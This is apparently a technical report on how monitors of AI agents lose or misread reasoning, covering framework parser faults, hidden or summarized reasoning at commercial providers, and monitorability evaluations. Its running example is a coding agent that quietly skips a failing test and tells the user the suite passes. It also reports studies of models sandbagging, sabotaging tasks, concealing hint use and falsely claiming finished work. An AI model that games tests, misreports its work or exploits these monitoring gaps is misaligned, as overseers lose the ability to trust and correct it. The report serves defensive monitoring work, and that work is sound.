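LangChain's parser for the older ReAct layout searches for "Action:", "Action Input:" and "Final Answer:", but not "Thought:", so a model's tool call will still run if it leaves that label out. The parser saves the model's whole text in a log attached to the action. A monitor that reads the whole log gets the reasoning whatever its label, but one that searches only for lines beginning with "Thought:" misses reasoning written without that label.

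The parser treats everything from "Action Input:" to the end of the text as the tool's input. If the coding agent writes a command and then adds that it is skipping the date test because it can't find the cause, the parser includes that explanation in the tool argument, and the command may well fail.

If the agent writes only "The date test still fails, so I'll skip it", with no action or final answer, the parser raises an error. By default, AgentExecutor, the loop in which LangChain runs these agents, then stops, and the error message contains the rejected text. LangChain's *handle_parsing_errors* shows that the library's current package for older agents has the same default.

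A developer can turn on retries instead. The executor then sends the model its failed attempt with a short correction, for instance that "Action:" is missing, and lets it try again. Because the failed attempt already contains the model's decision to skip the test, the second attempt may consist of the action alone. In that case, the only explanation for the action is in the failed attempt.

Logging determines whether anyone can read that attempt later. The executor records it as a step named "_Exception", but by default it doesn't return the list of steps unless the developer asks for it. The ordinary version of the executor also sends the failed text to any logging code that listens for agent actions, but the asynchronous version, which lets a program do other work while it waits, does not. A logger that listens only for agent actions would therefore miss failed attempts in the asynchronous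 version. Listening to the model calls themselves is safer, since the executor passes its listeners on to the model in both versions.

Even LangChain's developer log used to lose this text. Deepak S V explains in *Fixing blank thoughts in verbose for "_Exception" Action* that the log showed each failed attempt as the word "Thought:" with nothing after it. The correction made the text visible.

Reasoning can also be lost when parsing succeeds. When the model writes "Final Answer:", the parser returns only what follows the last occurrence of that label. The earlier text goes to code that handles the end of a run, but it does not appear in the list of steps, even when the developer has asked for the list. That text is the model's last reasoning before its answer, where a coding agent may decide that a test suite with a skipped test is good enough to report as passing.

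If a run hasn't finished after 15 steps, including failed attempts, a LangChain executor with default settings stops it and returns a fixed sentence saying that the agent stopped. Some LangChain agents can instead prompt the model for a final answer. If the model responds with another action, LangChain returns the entire text, including the thoughts, as the answer.

Other frameworks make similar choices. NVIDIA's *nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser* defines the same errors as LangChain for a missing action or action input. LlamaIndex, another agent library, lets developers write a function that decides whether the model retries after a badly formatted attempt or the run stops. The LlamaIndex *ReActAgent* tutorial instructs the model to always start with a thought. It also suggests holding back the stream until "Answer:" appears, so that users see only the result. This works for a chat window,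 but a monitor connected to the same filtered stream would miss every thought.

LangChain's *OUTPUT PARSING FAILURE* describes agents that depend on these parsers as legacy and suggests tool calling or structured output where possible. With native tool calling, the framework doesn't have to search text for the action. But any reasoning the model writes beside the call still needs a field, and it can go missing in the ways DeepSeek's did.

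### Accounting for every character

Most of these faults are easy to find with the raw output at hand and hard to find without it. The remedy is to store the raw output of every model call, including failed attempts, and to make the parser account for all of it. Instead of filling two fields, the parser returns a list of parts in their original order, each with one label: reasoning, answer, tool call or marker. The software then joins the parts and compares the result with the original:

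```
"".join(part.text for part in parts) == raw_output
```

If the comparison fails, the parser has dropped, duplicated, altered or moved something. The check would detect that vLLM and NVIDIA discard text that comes before an opening tag, and that vllm-mlx moves tool calls. It would also fail on harmless changes, such as vllm-mlx trimming blank space from the ends of a part, so the parser should keep that space and label it.

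The comparison alone would have missed the GLM-4.7 fault, because the strict parser lost no characters and put them all in the answer. A second rule catches this by allowing a known marker only in a part labeled as a marker. In the skipped-test example, the strict parser breaks this rule because it leaves the closing tag inside the answer, while the streaming parser fails the comparison because it removes the tag. Only the policy that splits at the closing tag can pass both checks, provided it keeps the tag as a separate part.

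The stored text has to be the model's unaltered output. According to jatseng-ai, vLLM had sometimes removed the token that opens a tool call before the parser received the text, and a comparison against incomplete text proves little. Token numbers are therefore a better record than decoded text. The record should also include the end of the prompt, because GLM-4.7's opening thinking tag was there, and without it no program can tell whether the output began inside a thinking block. The response in the GLM-4.7 forum thread has fields for the token numbers of both the prompt and the output, but both are null.

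NVIDIA's parser for DeepSeek R1 already returns the unprocessed text alongside the parsed reasoning, and the LangChain option that hesamzkr used does much the same, so none of this requires special software.

Keeping raw output takes fairly little storage. At about four characters per token, a million answers as long as those Qwen3-8B gave to science questions with thinking on would take up roughly 30 gigabytes before compression. Recording where each part starts and ends in the raw text, rather than storing a second copy of it, avoids doubling that. Privacy may be a bigger problem, since raw output can repeat anything a user typed or a tool returned, and the operator then has to control who can read it and for how long. Someone also has to update the list of markers for each new model, including models whose markers are ordinary phrases.

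The comparison needs the complete output, so a streaming interface will already have shown the user most of it before the comparison can run. Tool calls are easier to protect because the software can wait for the checks before running them. If either check fails, the software can hold the call and send the monitor the whole raw output.

The checks depend on markers, so they miss reasoning that has none. An explanation in the visible answer or a code comment passes both checks because every character has a valid label. A thinking block that loses both tags looks exactly like a long answer. Developers also can't run the checks on a commercial model if its provider does not release the raw output.

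## Monitoring through an interface that hides or summarizes reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold their commercial models' raw reasoning from ordinary customers, so only the provider can read it. A developer who builds an agent on one of these models receives its tool calls, its final answers and, on request, a summary of its reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the later Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude.

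### What a thinking block contains

In Anthropic's interface, the "display" setting controls what the developer can read in a thinking block. Anthropic states that no value returns the raw chain of thought. The table applies the three values to an invented case in which a coding agent reasons that it can't fix a date test and will skip it, writes a progress update for the user, and then edits the test file.

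| Display value | Block with the reasoning | Block with the progress update |
|---|---|---|
| omitted | Empty | Empty |
| updates (in beta) | Empty | "Fixed two tests. Editing the date test next." |
| summarized | "Weighing options for the last failing test." | "Fixed two tests. Editing the date test next." |

Fourteen models, including every Claude 5 model, omit the reasoning text by default. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return summaries by default. If a developer moves an agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 by changing only the model's name, and the request turns thinking on without specifying a display value, the agent will receive empty blocks instead of summaries, with no error. A monitor that treats an empty string as "no reasoning" would record that the new model doesn't think.

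The response contains the full reasoning, encrypted in the block's signature. The developer sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier thoughts. The developer pays for the reasoning and may store the encrypted copy, but cannot read it.

A request for a summary of the model's reasoning doesn't always return one. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that some models accept the "summarized" value but return no thinking text, and that others return no thinking block at all. For these models, a log of only the request settings would wrongly suggest that the monitor had a summary to read.

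### What a summary can leave out

A separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and Claude never sees the summaries. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, which is probably enough for a developer who wants to improve a prompt. But a monitor may need to see one particular sentence. If an agent writes pages about time zones and one line about skipping a test, an accurate summary could leave out that line.

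A clear summary is poor evidence that the original reasoning was readable, because if the model had drifted into a private shorthand, the summarizer might well have translated it into ordinary English. A summarizer, like a faulty parser, can also make an honest model look unfaithful by leaving out the model's mention of a planted cue.

Summaries of a model's reasoning can be written in the first person, so someone reading a log could easily mistake one for the reasoning itself. In a sample response from OpenAI, for example, a user asks for the capital of France and the summary begins, "I'm looking at a straightforward question".

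### Progress updates in the same kind of block

The Claude models that return progress updates in thinking blocks give each update its own block and signature, but when summaries are on, an update still looks like reasoning. In the example above, a monitor would receive two harmless lines and might conclude that it had read the agent's thinking about the date test, although one is a message to the user.

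The update appears immediately before the tool call it introduces, which helps a little in distinguishing it from reasoning. But the model can skip the update, and a reasoning block may then appear there instead. The "updates" value removes the ambiguity by hiding all the reasoning, so a monitor that reads the text in thinking blocks would receive only messages written for the user.

Even these updates may not be in the model's own words, because Anthropic returns a summary of each one, normally a sentence or two long. If a response hits its token limit soon after a tool call, the last block may contain a stock notice that this part was interrupted instead of the unfinished work. A monitor could easily pass that notice as harmless.

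Earlier models returned the text between tool calls as ordinary visible text. AWS documents that, starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's servers summarize this text and return it as a thinking block once a conversation contains a tool result. Short passages may come through unchanged, and the final answer always does. Customers cannot opt out. Because thinking text is off by default, a developer who switches to Fable 5 without changing the display setting can lose the agent's running commentary along with its reasoning.

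Matrix's blog post *Fable 5 as an agent* describes a small test by developers whose agents' replies had started to disappear. They had Fable 5 write four short stories in the middle of a task, each followed by a trivial command. Two stories came back word for word, and two came back as thinking blocks with no text block. Four trials can't establish a rate, but they show that a monitor can't rely on the block type to separate messages from reasoning.

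### Missing blocks and misplaced text

Several other changes to the response can mislead a monitor, and none of them raises an error.

A monitor can misread Claude's response when the developer's software switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn. A turn lasts until Claude has finished responding, which may take many tool calls. If the setting changes between a tool call and its result, Anthropic silently disables thinking for that request and may also remove earlier thinking blocks that no longer fit the structure of the turn. Anthropic advises developers to check whether the response contains thinking blocks, but their absence doesn't prove that thinking was disabled, because Claude also skips thinking on requests it finds simple. If the software had just turned thinking on, a monitor that saw no thinking in the response might conclude that the step was too easy to need any. Claude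 may instead have worked through a difficult step in its visible text.

**Forcing a tool call** makes the response start with the call, without a thinking block. If the call edits the date test, a monitor that flags only suspicious reasoning would pass the edit because it has no reasoning to flag. Any explanation would be in the tool argument or an earlier message. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject forced calls with an error, which is less convenient for developers but safer for monitoring because somebody will notice the error.

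When thinking is turned off on Claude Opus 5, thinking tags can appear in the visible answer, which is a known fault. A monitor that reads only the reasoning field finds it empty, as expected with that setting, and concludes that the model answered without reasoning. A monitor that reads the answer can mistake the stray tags for an attempt to hide something.

A different error occurs when Opus 5 prints a tool call as text. Anthropic notes that the call never runs but the turn completes normally. If the agent prints a command to run the tests, a monitor that searches the text for commands would record a test run that never happened, while a monitor of real tool calls would conclude that the agent had finished its work. The printed call also stays in the conversation and affects later turns, so the agent might continue as if the tests had run. Anthropic says the fault is most common in tool-heavy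 work such as search.

Anthropic may encrypt part of Claude's reasoning for safety reasons and return it in a block of type "redacted_thinking". Software that keeps only blocks of type "thinking" drops these blocks. The monitor would then treat the remaining text as complete, although it lacks the reasoning that Anthropic's safeguards flagged.

An agent may change models mid-conversation, for example when a safety filter refuses a request and a fallback model takes over. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so the interface drops them. If Fable 5.1 reasoned that a deployment should wait for a person's approval and Opus 5.5 then deployed, a monitor with the whole transcript might conclude that the agent knowingly ignored its own warning, even though Opus 5.5 never received it.

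### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI returns reasoning as "reasoning items", which contain no readable text unless the developer asks for a summary. Some organizations must verify their identity before they can use summaries with the latest models. If a developer chooses not to store responses on OpenAI's servers, each item also includes the reasoning in encrypted form.

OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about messages the model writes while it works. They arrive as ordinary messages labeled "commentary", and the completed answer is labeled "final_answer", so a monitor can tell a progress report from a reasoning summary. But the label is optional, and OpenAI warns that if a developer's software drops it, a progress report may be mistaken for a final answer. A monitor could then record "I'll inspect the logs" as the outcome of the task.

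OpenAI also removes reasoning items when a developer switches to another family of models or to a less capable model. But the response can include a reason code for each removal, so someone building a monitor can tell that the second model did not have the first one's reasoning.

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. In Google's Interactions API, reasoning appears as "thought steps", each with an encrypted signature and an optional summary. The signature is there even when the model has barely reasoned, so a monitor can learn little from its presence. A summary can be empty because the request was simple, summaries were off, or the thought was an image with no text to summarize, so a monitor can't conclude from an empty summary alone that the request was simple.

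Google's other interface, generateContent, has no thought steps and can attach a signature to any part of a response, including a tool call. Software written for one interface will therefore look in the wrong place when used with the other.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where reasoning appears | Thinking block | Reasoning item | Thought step, in the Interactions API |
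| Readable by default | Nothing on newer models; a summary on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Most a customer can request | Summary | Summary | Summary |
| Encrypted reasoning | In the block's signature | In the item, if OpenAI does not store the response | In the step's signature |
| Messages written during the work | In thinking blocks on some models, as summaries | Separate messages labeled "commentary" | No separate label described |

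Summaries can also disappear because of a fault at the provider. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user reports that one of OpenAI's summary settings had begun to return nothing. A second poster reproduced the fault on three GPT-5 models and found that the other settings still worked. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* describes a similar fault in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, where ordinary calls stopped returning summaries but streaming calls still returned them. In both cases, a monitor that took an empty summary to mean the model had not reasoned would have mistakenly reported a change in the model's behavior.

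### Why providers hide reasoning, and who might see it

Providers worry most about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Written reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Encryption alone did not stop them, because a user who altered earlier parts of a conversation could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning.

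Anthropic now checks whether the conversation before a thinking block has changed. If it has, the request fails unless the developer has agreed to have the affected blocks removed. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026. OpenAI added a similar check with GPT-6.2. The company describes its own removal of reasoning items as a safeguard against distillation.

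These protections interfere with some legitimate safety work. With both providers, if a safeguard deletes a malicious instruction it finds in an old tool result, the agent may lose all the reasoning that came after that result. On four Claude models, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. If an outside auditor replays a customer's transcript from an unlinked account, the auditor gets no error, but the model continues without its original reasoning, and that alone may change the replay's outcome.

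The risk of copying is a good argument against giving raw reasoning to anyone who opens an account, but a weaker one against giving an evaluator a limited number of transcripts under contract. Davies and Bearman accept the providers' concern and recommend access only for qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators embedded in the company. Even then, a contract can't undo a leak. Anthropic has raised the risk of accidental leaks in connection with a model's architecture, and raw reasoning could leak just as easily.

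The second concern is misuse. Models sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning and leave it out of the answer, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge. Anthropic adds that a model trained on copied reasoning may gain abilities relevant to cyberattacks or weapons without Claude's safeguards. These are reasons not to publish raw reasoning, but they are weaker reasons to withhold it from a government institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities, since its staff have to handle such material anyway.

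The privacy argument for hiding reasoning is harder to answer, because thinking blocks can contain private information. Anthropic argues that encryption protects this information when someone shares or leaks a transcript. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by running test tasks with invented data. But those tests only show how the model reasons in tests, and they don't help a customer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file during real use.

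The main argument for giving outsiders access to the chain of thought is that they can't otherwise check what providers report about monitorability. Davies and Bearman point out that legibility, faithfulness, detection rates and the benefit of reading the reasoning are all measured on the chain of thought. A provider can publish its scores without giving access, but then nobody outside can reproduce them.

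A provider has a better view than any customer because it can monitor the raw reasoning, but it may not always do so. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

Davies and Bearman cite two precedents for limited access to raw reasoning. In a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR received raw chains of thought from the participating developers under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning when that is proportionate to a specific safety question. Both examples concern particular assessments, and neither would let a customer read the reasoning behind its own agent's daily work.

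Davies and Bearman's request for "raw, unsummarised reasoning traces" is slightly too narrow. An evaluator who receives only the thinking block would miss any reasoning the model wrote in a comment or a message to the user. To measure the capture rate, the evaluator needs the raw output of each model call and a copy of what the provider's own monitor received.

### What an outside monitor can claim

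An outside monitor can make its strongest claims about what the agent did. When the developer's own software runs the tools, the developer has an exact record of every command and result. The developer also receives final answers in full. With this evidence, a monitor can show that the agent edited the date test to skip it and then reported a passing test suite, whatever the hidden reasoning contained.

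Summaries are useful mainly when they contain something alarming. A summary that mentions a plan to skip the test is a good reason to examine the edit. A harmless summary is much weaker evidence, because the summarizer may have left the plan out. All three providers report the number of reasoning tokens, which can show that a model reasoned but not what it wrote.

Developers can't reliably recover hidden reasoning by asking the model to copy it into its answer. On six Claude models, Anthropic may refuse such a request as an attempt to extract reasoning. The same rule covers system prompts and tool descriptions, so a scratchpad tool that asks for a running log of the model's reasoning could trigger a refusal. A developer may still ask Claude to explain its answer briefly, give its evidence or list what it did. These accounts can help a reviewer, but the model writes them for a reader, and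 they may not match the reasoning that led to the action.

A developer who has to inspect the reasoning itself can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, OpenAI's response format has a field for full reasoning text because the open-weight gpt-oss models return it. With an open-weight model, the developer has to deal with parser faults, but can find them by storing the raw output.

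The operator of a monitor for a closed model could truthfully report that it checked every tool call its software ran, every final answer, and the reasoning summaries it received. The operator could also report how many responses had an empty summary, a redacted block or no thinking block. It could not truthfully claim that the agent's reasoning contained no sign of misconduct, or that the monitor had seen all of that reasoning.

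## Choosing which parts of the output the monitor reads

Sending a monitor only part of the available text saves money and can keep misleading text away from it. But a monitor that reads just one part of the output works only if the model puts its reasoning there.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples leaves its reasoning field empty when it can't fix the date test. It edits the test file so the test never runs, and writes in a comment that it can't find the cause and wants the suite to pass. It then tells the user that the suite passes.

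| What the monitor reads | What it receives in this case | What it can miss in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning only | Nothing | All misplaced reasoning, and any action or claim that departs from the reasoning |
| Visible answer only | The claim that the suite passes | Native reasoning and anything in a tool argument |
| Actions only (tool calls and final answers) | The edit, the comment and the claim | Native reasoning |
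| Whole transcript | The edit, the comment, the claim and an empty reasoning field | Reasoning that a parser dropped or a provider withheld |

The action-only monitor does well here because the agent wrote its reasoning inside an action. If the agent had put that reasoning in its thinking block, the monitor would have had to judge the edit without seeing it.

### How OpenAI scores a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, compares three of these inputs, but not the visible answer alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the test suite as 13 evaluations covering 24 environments.

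The score multiplies two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

```
score = true positive rate × true negative rate
```

The score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flips a coin gets 0.25 and one that flags everything gets zero. The researchers rejected F1, a more common measure, because it changes with how often a model misbehaves. If a monitor is right about 99% of bad cases and 99% of innocent ones, its F1 falls as bad cases become rarer, while the product stays at about 0.98. This makes the product better for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

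One of the suite's three types of evaluation is the **outcome-property evaluation**, in which researchers can tell what the model did without relying on its reasoning. For example, they set a coding task that they believe is impossible, so a model that passes the tests must have tampered with them. The monitor has to detect the tampering from whatever it is given to read.

A **process evaluation** uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three routes to the answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those routes in the model's output. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took a different route, since it may have made an arithmetic error. The researchers therefore had no reliable negative cases, so they set the true negative rate to 1. As a result, a monitor that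 guessed by coin flip would score 0.5 on these problems instead of the usual 0.25.

An **intervention evaluation** changes the prompt and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint clearly matters, but nobody can say which individual answers it caused. The researchers calculate the smallest share it could account for:

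```
(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71
```

The monitor gets full marks for true positives if it reports the hint's influence for at least 71% of the answers that match the hint. It loses marks for reporting influence when there was no hint or when the model didn't choose the hinted option.

This calculation is unreliable when a hint has little effect, because chance differences can look like influence. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of the suite and corrected for this by using some samples to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. An apparent fall in one score late in a training run turned out to come from cases too noisy to report.

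### How reasoning-only and action-only monitors compare

*Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions (tool calls, tool results and final answers), or everything. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, reading only the reasoning worked much better than reading only the actions at every level of reasoning effort. Reading everything worked best.

This is good evidence for including native reasoning, but it doesn't show how well a monitor performs when the model writes its reasoning elsewhere. The researchers divide the output by location, so a plan in a code comment counts as part of an action. If a model starts planning in comments, the reasoning-only score may fall and the action-only score may rise, even though the model's reasoning is the same.

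Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest reasoning-only score of the models tested and a relatively high action-only score. It may have explained itself more in its answers, though the researchers did not test this. A developer who sees the same pattern after a model update should check where the new model puts its reasoning.

The definitions also don't mention the messages an agent writes between tool calls. If a developer uses these definitions to build one monitor that reads only reasoning and another that reads only actions, neither will read those messages unless the developer assigns them to one of the two. Another limitation is that all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may understand other OpenAI models unusually well.

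METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also tested monitors with and without access to agents' reasoning. The agents had a main task and a secret side task, and the monitors tried to spot the side task. Reading the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80% for GPT-5 at high effort, but only from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's gain may have been smaller because the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning, while they saw the full text of GPT-5's. But the monitors also caught Claude more often without the reasoning, and the two sets of runs were different.

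According to the news site Forkast, UK AISI also found that for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that read only actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that read the reasoning. In 76% of the continuations in which the model actively sabotaged its task, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it.

### When the reasoning looks fine and the output doesn't

A reasoning-only monitor can also miss problems when all the reasoning is in its proper place, because the model may do something different from what it planned. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes tests in which the model's tools don't work. GPT-5.6 Sol notices this in its reasoning and often plans to be open about it, but it may still present unverified work as finished in its final response. The older GPT-5.5 more often writes in its reasoning that it will proceed as if the changes had been made, which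 the monitor can catch.

Another test in the same card checks whether the model promises to keep working after the conversation ends, which it cannot do. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely makes such promises. When it does, it has often planned in its reasoning to avoid them, but its answer contains a subtle one anyway. Each score is based on only two to five cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss these promises.

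*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from other published tests. In one, a version of OpenAI's o3 was supposed to choose random strings as training data that would remove some of a model's abilities. It correctly identified the random strings in its reasoning, but in its tool call it selected readable commands meant to preserve the abilities. In another, it worked out ten correct answers but submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong ones.

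A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions can compare the agent's plan with what it did. This also prevents some false alarms. If an agent considers skipping a test but then repairs it, a monitor that reads only the reasoning may flag a plan the agent never carried out.

### What models acknowledge in their thinking and in their answers

Reading only the visible answer takes the least compute, and sometimes that answer is the only output a company stores. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how much it leaves out. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints, including a professor's opinion and a supposedly leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young counts these responses as influenced by the hint, although a model might have made some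 of these mistakes without it.

A program then searched the thinking and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

A monitor that searched only the thinking would have found such words in 87.8% of cases, compared with 32.8% for one that searched only the answers. Searching both would have found just 48 more cases than searching the thinking alone.

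The thinking-only share varied widely between models. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers contained a hint-related word. The kind of hint also mattered. Models often named the professor in their answers, but they left out hints from an unauthorized source more often.

Short answers and chance keyword matches can both raise the 55.4%, so it is not a rate of deliberate concealment. Young looked closely at more than 60 cases and found that, where models left out the hint most often, the visible answer was usually a single letter, with no reasoning and so no mention of the hint. Some of the search terms, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", can appear in ordinary reasoning, and they are more likely to match in thousands of tokens of thinking than in a short answer. Length limits cut off about 6.5% of the responses, though Young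 estimates that this changed the overall rates by at most about three percentage points.

The study supports reading the thinking, but its 0.5% figure covers only answers that mention a hint when the thinking doesn't, so it doesn't estimate how often reasoning is misplaced. A response with half of its working in the answer would not be counted if the thinking contained one of the search terms. The study also covered only thinking and answers on multiple-choice questions, so it couldn't detect an agent's reasoning in a shell command or a saved note. Because every model had a thinking channel, the results don't show what happens when a developer turns thinking off.

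### Why reasoning requested in the answer is a poor substitute

When developers can't read a model's native reasoning, they may ask the model to reason step by step in its answer. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compared these two kinds of reasoning in six open and commercial reasoning models.

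The two kinds of reasoning differed in style, with recurring differences in how much the model talked to itself, checked its work, backtracked, planned its response and signposted its structure. For some models, one or two of these features could distinguish them with more than 90% accuracy. Classifiers trained on other models did poorly on Claude, so the features weren't universal. The two kinds differed more on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which is when a monitor most needs good evidence.

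The researchers also tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew it was being monitored, its covert success rate was 47% when it reasoned in the output and 8% when it reasoned in its thinking. These rates come from one model on one kind of task, so they don't predict the gap for other models. The researchers attribute the difference to models stating their intent less often in the output. In a separate test with hints, visible reasoning was also much harder to use as evidence when models knew about the monitor.

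OpenAI gives two reasons to expect reasoning in the answer to differ from reasoning in the chain of thought. First, a model that reasons in its answer has to follow the rules for answers, such as being helpful and harmless, while training doesn't apply those rules to its chain of thought. Second, training rewards a reasoning model for chains of thought that lead to good answers, so the model tends to use what it writes there. An explanation written on request may be useful to the reader without having contributed to the decision.

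Young describes DeepSeek-R1 answering a question about diabetic patients with catheters. The model's thinking supported one option, but its answer chose the option in the hint instead and justified it with a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in the thinking. A monitor that read only the answer would have seen an apparently reasoned choice.

Asking the model questions afterwards has a similar problem. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, made monitoring more accurate. But the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply than when it saw the new chain of thought behind it, and a developer using a closed model usually gets only the reply.

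Despite this evidence, a monitor should use reasoning that a model writes in its answer without being asked, such as an agent's admission to the user that it skipped a test because it couldn't find the fault. But the evidence means a clean explanation in the answer should carry less weight than a clean chain of thought.

### Tokens, false alarms and persuasive text

| What the monitor reads | Tokens | Likely source of false alarms | Exposure to persuasive text |
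|---|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning only | Many | Plans that the model considers and drops | Avoids messages written for the user |
| Visible answer only | Few | Claims that the monitor can't check | High, since the model writes all of it for a reader |
| Actions only | Depends on the length of commands and tool results | Odd actions with no explanation | Answers, comments and tool results |
| Whole transcript | Most | More text to misread, but also more context | All of the above |

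Native reasoning can make up nearly all of the text a monitor reads. In Young's cases, the typical thinking trace was more than 4,000 tokens long, while many answers were one letter. Including the reasoning can also make the input too long for the monitor. METR found that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of the transcripts and DeepSeek R1 couldn't process 8.7%, mostly because of the added reasoning. METR recorded these failures as a suspicion score of zero in its analysis. A deployed monitor that did the same would pass its longest transcripts without reading them. METR plans to split long transcripts into chunks, which would help, although a plan and the action that carried it out may then end up in different chunks.

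Reading the reasoning may be worth the extra compute even for a monitor that uses little compute. When OpenAI gave monitors more computing time to examine its o4-mini model, their scores improved faster if they could see the chain of thought. With GPT-6 Astra, the company has extended monitoring for misaligned behavior to all tool-using work by outside customers, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost".

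Each false alarm takes human time to review. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs, so the higher catch rate for GPT-5 did not come from flagging more innocent runs. At that rate, if 100 of an operator's 100,000 runs involve sabotage, a monitor with an 80% catch rate finds 80 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Without reading the reasoning, it would find 52 and raise just as many false alarms. The thresholds are also uncertain, because each depends on only about six of METR's 120 innocent runs.

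In *Monitoring Monitorability*, false alarms also lowered many of the outcome-property scores. The researchers hadn't tuned the monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate, and some of the apparent false alarms were failed sabotage attempts. They report that false alarms haven't been a major obstacle for similar monitors on OpenAI's coding traffic, but they don't give the false-alarm rate there.

Some text in a transcript can also make a monitor less likely to flag a problem. While monitoring large training runs, the same researchers found a few cases in which text in a model's final response fooled the monitor. The text seemed designed to fool a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. A monitor that read only the native reasoning, rather than the whole transcript, would not have encountered it.

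An operator can get the benefits of both by running a reasoning-only monitor alongside the full one and investigating any run that either one flags. The researchers suggest studying such combinations. The operator would pay to process the reasoning twice, and if each monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, the pair will flag between 5% and 10%. The reasoning-only monitor also adds nothing when the reasoning field is empty, so it can't replace the full monitor.

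### Label every part and send all of it

The best default is to send the monitor the whole transcript in its original order, with a label on each part showing where it came from. In the date-test example, the monitor would receive this:

| Origin | Text |
|---|---|
| Native reasoning | Empty, reason unknown |
| Tool argument | An edit that skips the date test, with the comment "Can't find the cause, skipping so the suite passes" |
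| Tool result | 12 passed, 1 skipped |
| Message to the user | "The test suite now passes." |

The labels help the monitor decide how much to trust each part. The message is the agent's claim, and the tool result shows what the message left out. A tool result may also include text from a web page or a stranger's file, which the monitor should treat as evidence and never as an instruction. If the provider returns a summary of the reasoning, the label should identify it as a summary.

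The software has to assign these labels from its own record of where the text came from. If it relied on headings inside the text, a model or a web page could insert a false heading. The software should also never use the labels to decide what to withhold from the monitor, because a parser fault can put native reasoning in the answer field. A monitor that reads both fields still sees that reasoning, even though it is mislabeled.

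The monitor should treat an empty reasoning field as a separate case, because the field may be harmless or a sign that reasoning is missing. Finding nothing alarming in an empty field should not make the monitor less likely to flag the output.

The threshold can cause this even if the monitor's instructions forbid it. Suppose an operator sets the threshold using transcripts with full reasoning, where sabotage often comes with an explicit plan and gets a high score. The same sabotage without the plan may score below the threshold. The operator should set a separate threshold using runs without reasoning, and report the catch rate for those runs separately. For GPT-5 in METR's tests, that would mean reporting 52% for runs without visible reasoning instead of 80%.

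Even a complete and well-labeled transcript may not contain enough evidence. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, some models falsely reported completing a task when their tools were broken, and the monitor found no sign of this in their reasoning. Such a simple lie may not require any written reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. Reading the rest of the transcript doesn't fully make up for this, since the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths.

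## Keeping training from pushing reasoning out of the monitor's view

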